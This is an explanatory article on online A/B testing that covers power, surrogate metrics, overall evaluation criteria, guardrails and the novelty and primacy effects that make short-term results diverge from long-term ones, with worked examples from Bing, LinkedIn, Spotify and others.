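# Surrogate metrics and the gap between short-term and long-term effects in online experiments

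## What online experiments measure, and why they end early

In an online experiment, or A/B test, a company randomly assigns users of a website or app to the current version of a product (the control) or a changed version (the treatment) and compares how the two groups behave. Companies that run search engines, online shops, social networks, streaming services and AI assistants use these tests to decide which changes to release. Most tests last days or weeks, but the outcomes the companies care about most, such as how many subscribers stay for a year, take months to appear. Teams therefore use short-term measurements that they expect to help predict the later outcome. Such a measurement is called a proxy metric, and it becomes a surrogate when a team uses it in place of the long-term outcome to make a decision. Researchers study how well this substitution works and when it fails.

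### Random assignment and the treatment effect

In 2012 an employee working on Bing, Microsoft's search engine, suggested lengthening ad headlines by adding the line of text below to them. The idea sat in a backlog for more than six months until a developer coded it and showed it to a random share of users. Revenue rose by 12%, worth over $100 million a year in the United States, and the main measures of user experience did not significantly worsen (Kohavi, Tang and Xu 2020, *Introduction and Motivation*).

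Random assignment allowed Microsoft to conclude that the headlines had brought in the money. An example from the same authors shows how a comparison without it can mislead. Subscribers to Office 365, Microsoft's subscription software, who see error messages and crashes cancel less often than other subscribers, because heavy users run into more errors and are also less likely to leave. Comparing the two sets of subscribers directly would therefore measure heavy use. When a program assigns users to groups at random, each group has about the same share of heavy users and of every other kind of user, so the change being tested is the only systematic difference between the groups. The program usually picks a user's group from a scrambled form of their identifier, so the same person sees the same version at every visit.

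The treatment effect is the difference in an outcome that the change causes. Each user has two possible outcomes, one under each version, and nobody can observe both. Larsen, Stallrich and colleagues (2022), in *Statistical Challenges in Online Controlled Experiments*, define the average effect as the mean outcome if everyone had the treatment, minus the mean outcome if everyone had the control. The estimate is simply

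treatment effect ≈ mean of the treatment group − mean of the control group.

Comparing the groups works only if one user's outcome does not depend on which group another user is in. On a messaging service, people given a better tool may write more and their friends in the control group may write back, so the difference between the groups understates the tool's effect.

### Uncertainty, power and the number of users

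Suppose a video service shows a redesigned home page to 50,000 users and the old page to another 50,000, and counts how many start a paid subscription within two weeks. The control group has 5,000 new subscribers (10.0%), and the treatment group has 5,300 (10.6%). The estimated effect is 0.6 percentage points, or a 6% relative increase.

Two groups would differ a little by luck even if their pages were identical. The standard error measures the typical size of that difference, and here it is √(0.100 × 0.900/50,000 + 0.106 × 0.894/50,000), or about 0.19 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from 0.22 to 0.98 points. Gan (2025) explains in *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research* that if researchers repeated the study many times on fresh random samples, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect. Because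 the interval here excludes zero, the team calls the result statistically significant at the 5% level.

Power is the probability of reaching significance when a real effect of a given size exists. The convention is 80%. To plan a test, a team picks the smallest difference it cares about, from a rate p₁ to a rate p₂, and works out the number of users n in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

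The true difference has to be 2.8 standard errors from zero. The first 1.96 reach the threshold, and the other 0.84 ensure that 80% of the estimates, which vary by chance around the true difference, fall beyond it. For the video service to detect a rise from 10.0% to 10.5%, n is 7.84 × (0.0900 + 0.0940)/0.005², or about 57,700 users per group. Halving the effect roughly quadruples the number of users needed, so detecting a rise to only 10.25% takes about 228,300 per group.

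Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022), in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, criticize a published success story from a team that skipped this step. The team's new landing page converted 12 of 75 visitors, against 3 of 82 on the old one, a gain of 337%. With a base conversion rate of 3.7%, a test needs 41,642 users per group to detect a 10% relative improvement. With about 80, its power is around 3%, and a significant result is almost as likely to point in the wrong direction as the right one. Low power also makes a larger share of a company's wins false. If a company runs 1,000 tests and 100 of the changes are real improvements, roughly the success rate that Booking.com and Netflix have reported, then at 80% power it finds 80 of them. Chance adds about 22 false wins from the other 900, so 22% of its wins are false. At 20% power, 53% are false.

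Even very large companies can have too few users to detect changes that matter to them. In an example from Larsen and colleagues, a shop with $20 million in annual revenue needs 147,456 users per group to detect a 5% change in revenue. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue would want to detect a 0.02% change, which is worth $10 million a year, but it would need 9.2 billion users per group, more than the world's population.

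Tests of AI assistants follow the same design. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes how GitHub compares models for its coding assistant. Its engineers randomly divide a small fraction of eligible users of the code editor VS Code equally among the models. After a fixed period, they report each metric's relative change with a 95% interval. They do not adjust their significance tests for the number of metrics or candidate models. This is common but risky, because a team that looks at 20 independent metrics on a change with no effect has a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference.

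### Staged rollouts and health signals

In a staged rollout, a company releases a change to a growing share of users or machines and checks it at each stage. Xu, Duan and Huang (2018), in *SQR*, describe how LinkedIn does this. A feature goes first to a small percentage of users, to limit the damage if something is broken. It then goes to 50%, where the team measures its effect, because an even split gives the most precise estimate. The variance of the estimate is proportional to 1/(q(1 − q)), where q is the treated share, so treating 5% of users gives about five times the variance of an even split. Some teams then pause at around 75% to check that the servers can handle the load, and some keep a small group on the old version for a month or more as a holdout.

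A health signal is a measure that engineers watch during a rollout and that can stop or reverse it. *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta builds its health checks. Each check combines a measurement, such as the share of requests that end in an error, with a rule for passing and a list of the stages where the check applies. The rule can be a fixed limit, such as an error rate below 1%, or a comparison with matched machines that still run the old version. The comparison is less distorted by daily and weekly swings in traffic, because these affect both sets of machines. When a check fails, the system either rolls the change back or pauses it and alerts an engineer.

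Other rollouts assign devices at random. *Design-Based Anytime-Valid Inference for Randomized Experiments with Delayed Outcomes and Staggered Entry* (2026) analyses one in which a random half of the devices received a new release and the other half kept the existing software. The researchers counted out-of-memory errors, the crashes that occur when a program keeps claiming memory without releasing it. Some devices crash within minutes and others after hours, but the excess errors on the new release appeared almost immediately.

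Statistical power matters here as much as in an ordinary test. Meta's engineers skip some checks at the smallest stages, where too few machines run the change to support a conclusion. They have also learned that owners start ignoring a check that raises false alarms, and over one year they cut the false-positive rate from 12.1% to 2.7%. They have limited time as well, because other releases wait in the queue while they watch for what KL and colleagues call "slow burns", faults that become visible only after hours of traffic. A harm that builds up over months will pass through every stage unless somebody has already found an early sign of it to watch.

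### How long tests last

The most common figure, that most experiments in the industry run for two weeks or less, comes from *Top Challenges from the first Practical Online Controlled Experiments Summit* (2019), a joint paper by 34 experts who met in December 2018. They came from 13 organisations, including Amazon, Google, Netflix and Stanford University. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical range of 3 days to 3 months. Social networks can run shorter experiments because their users come back daily, while travel sites need much longer to observe bookings. On the Chinese platform WeChat, experiments ran for an average of 8.21 days, according to *Enhancing External Validity of Experiments with Ongoing Sampling* (Wang, Huang and Han, 2025). The average rose to 9.91 days in the year after WeChat gave its teams a tool that shows when the users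 in a test resemble the whole user base, though a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes. Many WeChat tests stop early because of bugs and wrong settings, so the tests that end in a decision probably run somewhat longer than the average.

One reason experiments end early is that a large site collects the users it needs within days. Extra weeks then add little, because most of the people who visit in the second week also visited in the first. Xu and colleagues found that for almost all of LinkedIn's metrics, the gain in precision from waiting shrank drastically after the first week. Testing on 10% of users for one week gives a much narrower confidence interval than testing on 5% for two weeks, though most of the colleagues they polled thought the longer test was more likely to give a significant result. LinkedIn still advises running the 50% stage for at least a full week,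 since a one-day test contains too many heavy users.

Experiments also end early because teams want to move quickly. Platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run from 10,000 to over 100,000 experiments a year, and a slow test delays whatever its team would have built next. Even at about six days each, four stages at LinkedIn added up to nearly a month per feature.

Longer tests can also hurt users and revenue, because they delay a good change for the control group or prolong a harmful one for the treatment group. A small, long test can do more damage than a large, short one. In LinkedIn's example, a change lowers revenue by 1%. Testing it on 10% of users for two weeks loses as much revenue as 1.4 days of full exposure and still cannot detect the drop. Testing it on 50% of users for two days loses only one day's worth and is enough to detect it.

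Some tests end early because teams can watch results arrive almost live and stop at the first statistically significant one. This habit, known as peeking, raises the false positive rate far above the nominal 5%.

### Three gaps between the test and what matters

A well-run two-week test gives a sound estimate of the two-week effect on the metrics the team recorded. Using that estimate to predict later effects can go wrong in three ways.

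The effect on the same metric can change over time. Suppose a music app adds a bright new button and listening rises by 3% in the first week because people are curious. By the tenth week, the increase is gone.

A short-term metric can also diverge from the long-term outcome it stands in for. Suppose a news app doubles its notifications. Users open the app more often in every month measured, but more of them cancel at the end of the year.

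The company's long-run outcome can also differ from what is good for the user. For example, a mobile game might keep its players paying for years even though most of them would say in a calm moment that they wish they had stopped after a month.

These gaps call for different remedies. A longer test would show that the music app's button has a fading effect on listening. The news publisher needs evidence that connects app opens to cancellations, which more months of counting opens would not provide. The game company records only payments and play, so even a much longer test would not measure its players' regret. The gaps can also overlap. When a team uses two weeks of viewing as a surrogate for two months of viewing, the surrogate is the long-run metric measured earlier, and it fails exactly when the effect changes with time.

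### The 2026 workshop on long-term evaluation

The fullest public account of how companies handle the first two problems is the August 2026 paper by Sigerson and colleagues. It grew out of a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and 4 universities, and its authors include staff of Pinterest, Netflix, Meta, Google and Airbnb. The organisers drafted propositions beforehand from public evidence and their own experience. The group spent eight hours discussing and revising them, and the organisers then refined the text with the participants. Their model problem is to use seven days of clicks, likes and return visits to predict how a change to a ranking algorithm will affect the number of daily users six months later. They suggest that a similar problem may exist for chatbots when the language model or its standing instructions change.

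Much of the paper relies on its participants' views. Its authors tried to support each proposition with public evidence as well, but they concede that this was not always possible. They usually report agreement in phrases such as "most participants" rather than as a count, and readers cannot check the unpublished experiments on which those participants relied. Most participants work, or have worked, for companies that depend on short tests, so they have rare knowledge of the subject and perhaps some reason to think well of the method. The authors also say that systematic public evidence on how effects develop over time remains scarce. The published experiments cited in the paper are stronger evidence than its reports of consensus, which are the informed opinions of people who have seen many tests that outsiders have not.

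## The overall evaluation criterion

A change to a product usually moves many metrics, and some of them conflict. *Powerful A/B-Testing Metrics and Where to Find Them* (Jeunen, Pokharna and colleagues, 2024) describes this problem at ShareChat, a short-video platform, where a change might lead users to have fewer but longer sessions, and to watch more videos but respond to fewer of them. A team that decides afterwards which metric matters can nearly always find one that favours its own work. Companies guard against this by agreeing before the test on an overall evaluation criterion (OEC), the metric or weighted combination of metrics used to judge whether a change is a success.

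A weighted combination gives a single score to a change that improves some metrics and worsens others. Suppose a search engine awards 10 points for each 1% rise in sessions per user, 3 points for each 1% rise in successful searches and 1 point for each 1% rise in revenue. A change that raises revenue by 4% and lowers sessions by 0.5% scores 4 − 5 = −1, so the team drops it. With these weights, a 1% rise in sessions is worth as much as a 10% rise in revenue. Bing's criterion also weighs revenue against sessions per user and other measures of the user's experience. *Harnessing the Power of Interleaving and Counterfactual Evaluation for Airbnb Search Ranking* (2025) describes a simpler criterion that adds two estimates of a new ranking's benefit, each with a weight of 0.5.

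The choice of criterion can determine what a whole department works on. According to *Introduction and Motivation*, several hundred people on Bing's relevance team work together to raise one criterion by 2% a year. Some of the thousands of treatments they test look good by luck, so the team retests each successful idea and counts only the gain from the retest.

### Goal, guardrail and diagnostic metrics

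A goal metric measures what the company ultimately wants, such as its number of subscribers next year or its share of all web searches. A single change rarely moves a goal metric enough to detect in a short test, so experimenters use the overall evaluation criterion instead.

A guardrail metric measures something that a change must not worsen beyond a set limit, even if the change improves the criterion. *A Dirty Dozen* (Dmitriev, Gupta and colleagues, 2017) gives page load time as the usual example at Microsoft. Almost any new feature makes a page slightly slower, so teams accept small delays and generally refuse large ones. A company could get the same result by giving load time a very large weight in the criterion, but a separate limit is easier to explain.

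*Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) details the non-inferiority tests Spotify uses to check its guardrails. In the paper's example, a team wants people to play more music and uses podcast minutes as a guardrail, in case the extra music replaces podcasts. The team sets a margin, the largest loss it will tolerate, and the guardrail passes only if the data rule out a bigger loss.

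Suppose the margin is 1%, the estimated change in podcast minutes is −0.3% and the standard error is 0.25 points. The lower end of a one-sided 95% interval is −0.3 − 1.645 × 0.25, or about −0.7%, so the change passes the guardrail. With a quarter as many users, the standard error doubles, the lower end falls to −1.1%, and the same estimate fails. If the rule instead rejected only changes with a statistically significant drop, smaller tests would be easier to pass, and a test too small to detect any drop would pass every change.

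Adding guardrails makes it harder to release a harmless change. If a test has five independent guardrails and a harmless change has an 80% chance of passing each, the change passes all five only 33% of the time (0.8⁵). Schultzberg and colleagues show that because a change has to pass every guardrail, teams need more power but not a stricter significance level for each one.

Companies differ in how firmly they hold to these limits. *AgentX* (2026) describes a recommender system that AI agents help to revise, in which a breach leads to human review. Reviewers can still approve a change that does moderate damage if its benefit is large enough. This avoids rejecting good changes over minor breaches, but it turns the guardrail back into a trade-off and leaves users dependent on the reviewers' judgement.

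Diagnostic metrics help a team understand why the criterion moved. Dmitriev and colleagues report that most Microsoft teams compute hundreds of metrics per experiment but use only a handful to make the decision. Judging an experiment by a diagnostic metric can be a mistake. When Microsoft moved a block of links higher up the MSN.com home page, the block's click-through rate fell by 40% because users saw it 200% more often but clicked on it only 74% more. Total clicks on the page stayed about the same, revenue went up, and the team judged the result good.

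Schultzberg and colleagues doubt that one criterion can serve a large and varied company. Designing it takes long research and wide agreement, and people struggle to interpret a complicated formula when its value changes. They propose a written decision rule instead. In the basic version, a team releases a change if at least one success metric improves significantly and every guardrail passes. The full rule adds checks for deterioration and for faults in the experiment. The rule is easier to read than a weighted sum, but it does not specify how much loss in one success metric is acceptable for a gain in another. Both approaches depend on choosing the right metrics.

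### Properties of a good criterion

Kohavi, Tang and Xu (2020), in *Metrics for Experimentation and the Overall Evaluation Criterion*, say that a criterion must be measurable during the experiment and sensitive enough to show the effects of ordinary changes. The company should also believe that improving it causes progress towards the long-term goal. This remains a belief because a two-week test cannot confirm it, and the formal conditions for a valid surrogate are hard to meet.

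A metric's sensitivity depends partly on how a team defines it. Average revenue is noisy because some customers spend far more than others. *Measuring Metrics* (Dmitriev and Wu, 2016) cites a Microsoft finding that counting at most $10 per user let a test detect changes 30% smaller with the same number of users. Because the number of users needed grows with the inverse square of the effect, the cap improved sensitivity about as much as doubling the number of users would have (1/0.7² ≈ 2).

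A criterion should also be hard to improve by doing something plainly bad. Raising prices lifts this month's profit, and filling a page with ads lifts this week's revenue. *Seven Pitfalls to Avoid when Running Controlled Experiments on the Web* (Crook, Frasca and colleagues, 2009) lists choosing a criterion that can be improved in this way as its first pitfall. A metric can develop this problem once people start trying to raise it. A participant in the 2026 workshop told Sigerson and colleagues how this might happen. A company finds that users who are active at 7 days are often active at 60 days, and then sends everyone a notification every 7 days. Activity at 7 days rises, but it no longer predicts activity at 60 days as it did before.

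It is difficult for a metric to be both sensitive and hard to inflate. Clicks respond to almost any change but are easy to inflate, while return visits are hard to inflate but few changes affect them within two weeks.

### The Bing bug and the decomposition of queries

Bing's executives had two main long-term goals, the site's share of all web queries and its revenue per search. Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012) report in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* that when a bug in an experiment showed some users very poor results, distinct queries per user rose by over 10% and revenue per user by over 30%. Users searched again when they could not find what they wanted, and they clicked on more ads because the ads looked more relevant beside the bad results. If Bing had used either metric as its criterion, it would have rated the bug among its most successful changes.

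Kohavi and colleagues worked out what had gone wrong by splitting the monthly query count into three factors:

distinct queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × distinct queries per session

A session starts with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. Suppose 1,000 users each have 10 sessions a month with 2 queries per session, for a total of 20,000 queries. If poor results push queries per session up to 2.3, the total rises to 23,000. If disappointed users later cut back to 8 sessions a month, the total falls to 18,400, below the original 20,000.

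The number of users cannot serve as a criterion, because the experiment's design fixes how many people are in each group. A clear departure from the planned split is a sign of a bug. Queries per session is hard to interpret, because more queries may mean that people are struggling and fewer may mean that they have given up. Kohavi and colleagues would aim to reduce this number only if users still complete their tasks.

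They therefore chose sessions per user as the key part of Bing's criterion, reasoning that satisfied users come back more often. They would have preferred to count tasks per user, but had no good way to tell where one task ended and the next began. They still aimed to increase revenue, but without hurting measures such as sessions per user. They also assumed that a better experience would eventually attract more users, an effect this kind of experiment cannot measure.

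### The degraded search experiment

The argument for sessions per user is sensible, but for a short test it also matters how quickly the number falls when search gets worse. *Evaluating and Predicting User Engagement Change with Degraded Search Relevance* (Song, Shi and Fu, 2013) describes an experiment in early 2011 that gave Microsoft evidence on this. For 47 days, half of 2.2 million users in the United States received results from an older and deliberately inferior ranking algorithm. For example, a search for "yahoo email" returned Yahoo's home page first instead of the mail page, followed by a how-to article and a Wikipedia entry.

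Sessions per user rose for the first three days and then declined, but the drop did not become statistically significant until almost two weeks into the experiment. Song and colleagues attribute the early rise to people trying again to finish their searches, not to curiosity about something new (a novelty effect). A team that stopped after three days would have seen its criterion improve even though the search results were worse. Over the whole experiment, users with the worse results were active on 4.500 days on average, against 4.515 in the control group. This 0.3% difference was statistically significant, though Song and colleagues found no sign that more people had abandoned the search engine.

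Other measures changed as soon as the results got worse. Users with the worse results made 3.66 distinct queries per session on the first day, compared with 3.57 in the control group, and their query success fell significantly. Song and colleagues counted a query as successful if the user clicked on a result and stayed there for more than 30 seconds.

Dilution was one of several causes of the delay in sessions per user. Almost every query had some change in its top ten results, but many kept the same top three, which are the ones most people look at. The researchers picked out about 450 queries that human raters had found much worse under the old algorithm, then followed roughly 5,000 users in each group who encountered one of these queries only after the third week. Among these users, sessions fell by about 5% within days and by as much as 20% at the peak. Distinct queries per user rose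 for about a week and then dropped below the control group, as in the example with 1,000 users. People also began to reserve the search engine for easy tasks such as finding a site by name, and these queries rose from about 40% of the total to as much as 64%. Because the researchers selected this small group after the fact, its figures are better evidence of the sequence of events than of the size of the loss among all users.

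Noise was another cause. Dmitriev and colleagues point out that for many counts per user, the confidence interval does not narrow as a test runs longer. Sessions per user is one of these counts, so running a test for extra weeks helps mainly if the effect grows.

The experiment suggests that measuring whether people completed their task can reveal a problem earlier than measuring whether they came back. A forecasting exercise by Song and colleagues is consistent with this. They trained a model on the first three weeks of data to predict whether a regular user's sessions would rise or fall in the fourth. Using past session counts alone, the model was about as accurate as chance. Adding clicks improved it substantially, and with all 60 measures it was right 72% of the time. None of the 15 most heavily weighted measures was a session count. Song and colleagues advise running such tests for at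 least two weeks and not treating good results in the first few days as a success.

But query success also misclassifies some searches. Dmitriev and Wu give the example of someone who searches for the time in Rome, reads the answer on the results page and clicks on nothing. The metric counts this search as a failure, so a team that improved such answers would see its success rate fall.

### Testing a metric on past experiments

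One way to find out how often a metric misleads is to apply it to old experiments whose results people already understand. Dmitriev and Wu describe the system Bing built for this. They collected more than 100 experiments from different parts of the product, including some with known bugs and some in which the existing metrics had failed, and labelled each one as good or bad for users.

At Bing, the owner of each experiment and a panel of analysts decided whether to label a change as good by reviewing its metrics together with user studies and feedback. They did not take a release as proof that a change was good, because Bing ran some experiments only to learn about users, released infrastructure changes that users never noticed, and held back early versions of good ideas. The panel had to look beyond the existing metrics because labels based on them alone would have favoured the metrics that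 Bing wanted to replace.

The system then computes two main scores for a candidate metric. Sensitivity is the average size of its test statistic over all the experiments, or more simply the share of experiments in which it moved significantly. Label agreement is the share of all experiments in which the metric moved significantly in the right direction, which is down for a metric such as page load time.

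If a click metric moves significantly in 40 of 100 labelled experiments and matches the label in 34 of them, its agreement is 34%. If sessions per user moves significantly in only 4 and matches the label every time, its agreement is 4%. Something like this happened at Bing, where sessions per user had the lowest agreement of the common metrics that Dmitriev and Wu compared. They explain that people need roughly the same number of web searches whatever Bing does, so a change can raise sessions only by winning searches from a competitor, which few changes can do in two weeks. Among simple metrics, the click rate on web results agreed best with the labels, and Bing's own measures of search success did even better.

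The scores also show that the bug was part of a wider pattern. Queries per user, queries per session and ad click rate all matched the labels better when a decrease counted as good.

Small changes in a metric's definition can greatly affect its usefulness. Dmitriev and Wu compared the time until a user's first click with the time until the first long click, one that keeps the user away from the search engine for at least 30 seconds. The long-click version was 84% more sensitive and agreed with three times as many labels. In the two experiments where the metrics moved in opposite directions, the long-click version was right. By contrast, changing the 30-second threshold to 15 or 60 seconds made little difference.

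The agreement score ignores wrong answers, which is a weakness when it is used to choose a criterion. A metric with 40 right and 15 wrong would score higher than one with 35 right and none wrong. Dmitriev and Wu accept this because disagreements usually have known causes and show up in other metrics. That is reasonable for an analyst who reads the whole scorecard, but riskier if the decision rests on one number.

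Jeunen and colleagues count false positives, misses and sign errors separately. They measure false positives with A/A tests, in which both groups get the same product and any significant difference is due to chance. A miss is an experiment in which a metric failed to register an important change, and a sign error is one in which it moved significantly in the opposite direction to a known result. At ShareChat, daily active users, time spent and a count of people who responded to videos produced no sign errors. A decision rule that used all three, with a correction for multiple tests, cut misses by 35% compared with daily active users alone.

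A record with no sign errors is limited evidence, since zero errors in 100 experiments would still be compatible with a true error rate of 3%. ShareChat's known results also came mostly from significant movements in its main business metric or its guardrails, so the exercise mainly shows that the metrics are consistent with one another during tests. Bing's reviewers, by contrast, drew on outside evidence about what was good for users.

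Companies can test a whole decision rule in the same way. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) estimates how much a main business metric would have gained in total if a given rule had decided every past experiment. Adding up the measured effects of the changes that pass overstates the gain, because the noise that helps a change pass also inflates its measured effect. Running more experiments of the same size does not remove this bias. Sigerson and colleagues report that Netflix deals with it by cross-validation. In outline, analysts use one part of the data to decide which changes pass and the rest to measure the effects of those changes.

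## Why an effect changes with time

Even a well-chosen criterion can give different results in week two and week ten, because the treatment effect itself can grow, shrink or come and go. Participants in the 2026 workshop agreed that this happens for many reasons, and Sigerson and colleagues suggest that knowing the reason helps analysts judge how far off a short test is likely to be. Each reason produces its own curve when analysts plot the daily difference between treatment and control.

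### Six mechanisms

A novelty effect starts high and falls as users' curiosity fades, and it can settle above, at or below zero. Pinterest saw such a decline when it tested badges, the small marks on an app's icon that signal something new. Daily users rose by 7% soon after the test began, but the lift later shrank to 2.5%. Pinterest ran the test for more than a year, so the 2.5% is good evidence of a lasting gain. A forecast based on the early figure would have been almost three times as large.

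A primacy effect occurs when a change performs worse at first because users are accustomed to the old version. The measured effect starts low, often below zero, and rises. Clear cases are harder to find. Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Novelty and Primacy*, describe a Microsoft application that showed some users a special page about what was new after an update, while the control group saw the regular page with a small notice in the corner. The treatment group viewed the regular page 5.07% less than the control group in the first three days, but only 1.23% less by the third week, when the difference was no longer statistically significant. The researchers attribute the early change to users' learning. However, the treatment group saw the special page only once, and both groups then saw the same thing. One lost view is a smaller share of a user's total as the weeks pass, so the measured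 effect would have risen toward zero even if nobody had learned anything.

User learning is a lasting change in behaviour caused by prolonged exposure. The effect moves away from its starting value and levels off at a new one as habits settle. Google users, for example, gradually become more willing to click on ads after seeing better ones and less willing after seeing worse ones. Learning can also persist after its cause is gone. Kohavi and colleagues describe a Microsoft experiment in which a bug gave users a very bad experience, and three months later those users had still not fully returned to their earlier behaviour.

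Some changes only bring forward purchases or visits that would have happened anyway. The daily effect is positive at first and then negative, and the cumulative effect returns to about zero. If a discount leads 100 customers to buy in week one instead of week three, a one-week test counts 100 extra sales and a three-week test counts none. The workshop paper lists this "pull-forward" effect but gives no measured example. The closest example it cites is from Airbnb, where researchers found that the time between booking and stay can distort short pricing tests. Airbnb's tests of pricing algorithms typically last four months.

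An effect can also fade because a recommender system runs out of good things to recommend. Chen, Liu and Xu (2018), in *Automatic Detection and Diagnosis of Biased Online Experiments*, found early gains that faded in LinkedIn's People You May Know, which suggests contacts from a limited pool. Suppose a member would like to connect with 20 people, and each week a new algorithm finds half of those who remain, while the old one finds 30%. The new algorithm yields 10, 5 and 2.5 connections in the first three weeks, compared with 6, 4.2 and 2.9 for the old one. The weekly effect falls from +67% to +19% to −15%, although the member's tastes never change and the new algorithm is still ahead in total. Chen and colleagues group such cases with novelty effects because the curves look alike, but in these cases a larger pool would prolong the gain.

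An effect can also vary with the calendar, in a pattern that may repeat every week or every year. At LinkedIn, some changes have a different effect at weekends, and when a test of such a change starts on a weekend, its first week looks very much like a novelty effect. An effect can also depend on both the date and the time since release. *TEA-Time* (Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues, 2026) used a large archive of headline tests to study ways of carrying an effect over from one date to another. A method that considered only the date of measurement gave precise but biased estimates when the effect also depended on how long ago the change had been made. A method that accounted for the time since the change was less precise but came closer to the true effect.

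### Trends that are only noise

Kohavi and colleagues report that most suspected novelty and primacy effects at Microsoft were statistical artefacts. They trace these artefacts to graphs of the cumulative effect, which use all the data collected up to each day.

Suppose a change has no effect, and each user visits once during a 21-day test, with the same number of users arriving each day. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of users, so on day 1 it is √21, or about 4.6, times as large as on day 21. About 95% of day-21 estimates would fall within 1.96 day-21 standard errors of zero, which is only 0.43 day-1 standard errors (1.96/4.6). Chance alone puts the day-1 estimate outside that range 67% of the time, and the day-2 estimate outside it 55% of the time. A team that compares its first readings with the results of finished tests will therefore often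 think it has found a large effect.

The cumulative readings also seem to move steadily, because each one contains all the earlier data. If day 1 happens to show −0.6% and each of the next three days shows exactly zero, the cumulative effect is −0.6%, −0.3%, −0.2% and −0.15%. A straight line fitted to these points crosses zero before day 5, and a hopeful team may conclude that users are getting used to the feature. Kohavi and colleagues show a similar graph from a real A/A test, in which the fitted line becomes positive by the sixth day but the curve later settles around zero.

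A trend can also be real in the data without any change in how users respond. LinkedIn usually analyses only the users who reach the changed feature, but from then on it counts everything they do, including on days when they do not see the feature. The cumulative effect is then a weighted average:

cumulative effect = w × effect on days with the feature + (1 − w) × effect on other days

w is the share of the metric that comes from days with the feature. Chen and colleagues give the example of a prompt that doubles the invitations a member sends on the day it appears and has no effect on other days. Suppose each member has a 20% chance of getting the prompt on any day and would otherwise be equally active every day. On day 1, everyone in the analysis has seen the prompt that day, so w is 1 and the effect is 100%. By their formula, w is 25% after a week and 21% after two, and it levels off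 at 20%. The measured effect falls with w, from 100% to about 20%, although the prompt still doubles invitations on the days it appears.

Running a test for longer does not remove all such problems. In *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments*, Dmitriev, Frasca and colleagues (2016) warn that an apparent long-term effect may come more from unstable cookies, or from differences in who remains in the test, than from the change being tested. Cookies are small browser files that sites use to recognise visitors. When people delete their cookies, the testing software may put them in the other group, which blurs the difference between the groups.

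Haulk, Richardson and Soriano (2026), in *Testing for trends in online experiments*, report that real trends are common at YouTube, and that most are smooth and nearly straight over moderate periods. YouTube's staff regard an upward trend as a sign of an effective change. This can be reconciled with Microsoft's experience, because Kohavi and colleagues also found that significant effects grew more often than they faded. They were warning mainly about the first few days and about trends judged by eye.

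### Detecting novelty and primacy

Analysts can look for novelty by comparing users by days of exposure instead of by date, since people enter a test on different days. Sadeghi and colleagues tried this on an experiment at msn.com, Microsoft's news site, that replaced a button for the Outlook.com email site with one that opened the Mail app. Clicks on the button rose by 28%, and clicks on the button next to it by 27%. The daily figures then fell quickly. The researchers believe people were clicking out of confusion, and Microsoft stopped the test early. A graph by date showed a significant effect on total clicks on the first day, none for several days, and another on the last. A graph by days of exposure showed the decline more clearly.

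The second graph has a different problem, which is that only frequent visitors reach a fifth day of exposure. Suppose half of the users visit once and respond to a change by clicking 10% more, while the other half visit daily and click 2% more. If both halves otherwise click equally often, the effect is 6% on the first day of exposure and 2% on the fifth, although nobody's response has changed. Fewer users also reach each further day, so the confidence intervals widen. As simpler checks, Kohavi and colleagues suggest looking only at new users, who have no old habits, or leaving out the first week.

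LinkedIn automated the search, since its experimenters usually had no idea that their tests contained a novelty effect. Its program takes the effects for each of the first seven days and fits this curve to them:

effect on day t = b₀ + b₁/t^0.35 + b₂/t²

By day 7, the last term falls to 2% of its initial size, so it fits a sharp early drop. The middle term is still at 51%, so it fits a gradual decline. The program flags a novelty effect if the curve explains at least 80% of the variation between days, if it only rises or only falls, and if the largest and smallest daily effects differ significantly, for example at the 0.5% level. Chen and colleagues found that tests of large redesigns, notifications or badges, and recommendations from a limited pool are especially prone to novelty effects.

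The rule cannot separate novelty from a weekend effect. It also does not estimate the size of the novelty effect, because each day's users include both newcomers and people who have seen the change many times. To measure the effect, Chen and colleagues suggest giving the change to half of the treatment group first, waiting until the effect is stable, and then giving it to the other half. The difference between the two halves is the novelty effect.

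Sadeghi and colleagues wanted an estimate that needs only an ordinary two-group test. Their model, which uses "user learning" for novelty and primacy as well, assumes that a control user's average outcome in period t is α + βₜ, where α is a baseline and βₜ is whatever the calendar adds in that period. A treated user's average is α + βₜ + τ + δₜ, where τ is the initial effect of the change and δₜ is the part learned since the first period, so δ₁ is zero. The change in the treatment group's average between period 1 and period t is βₜ − β₁ + δₜ. In the control group it is βₜ − β₁. Subtracting one from the other removes the calendar and leaves the learned part:

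δₜ ≈ (Tₜ − T₁) − (Cₜ − C₁)

where T and C are the two groups' averages. This is called a difference-in-differences estimator. Suppose control users average 2.00 clicks in week one and 2.20 in week two, because of a holiday, while treated users average 2.30 and 2.35. The treated users' clicks rose, but the estimate is 0.05 − 0.20 = −0.15, so the initial effect of 0.30 has halved. In the msn.com test, the researchers split each user's time in the experiment into two halves and compared them in the same way. The estimate was negative and significant (p = 0.0083).

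The two-group method is precise because it compares the same people at two times. If a person's outcomes in two periods have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the estimate is 8(1 − ρ)σ²/n, where σ² is the variance between users and n is the total number of users. The main alternative, which Google developed, moves a fresh group of users to the new version in each period. With k equal groups, its variance is 2kσ²/n. A test with 14 daily periods needs 15 groups, so this variance is 30σ²/n. The two-group method's variance is 4σ²/n when the correlation is 0.5.

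The gain in precision depends on the assumptions that the calendar affects both groups equally and that the effect of the change does not vary with the season. The estimator would count any such variation as learning. Users must also keep the same identifier throughout and must not influence one another. Sadeghi and colleagues say that a seasonal effect large enough to spoil the estimate is rare. However, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, report from their work at Google that even small shifts in the immediate effect can hide the much subtler long-term one, and that correcting for these shifts by modelling was basically impossible. The two-group method is therefore more useful for noticing a large novelty effect than for measuring a small, slow one.

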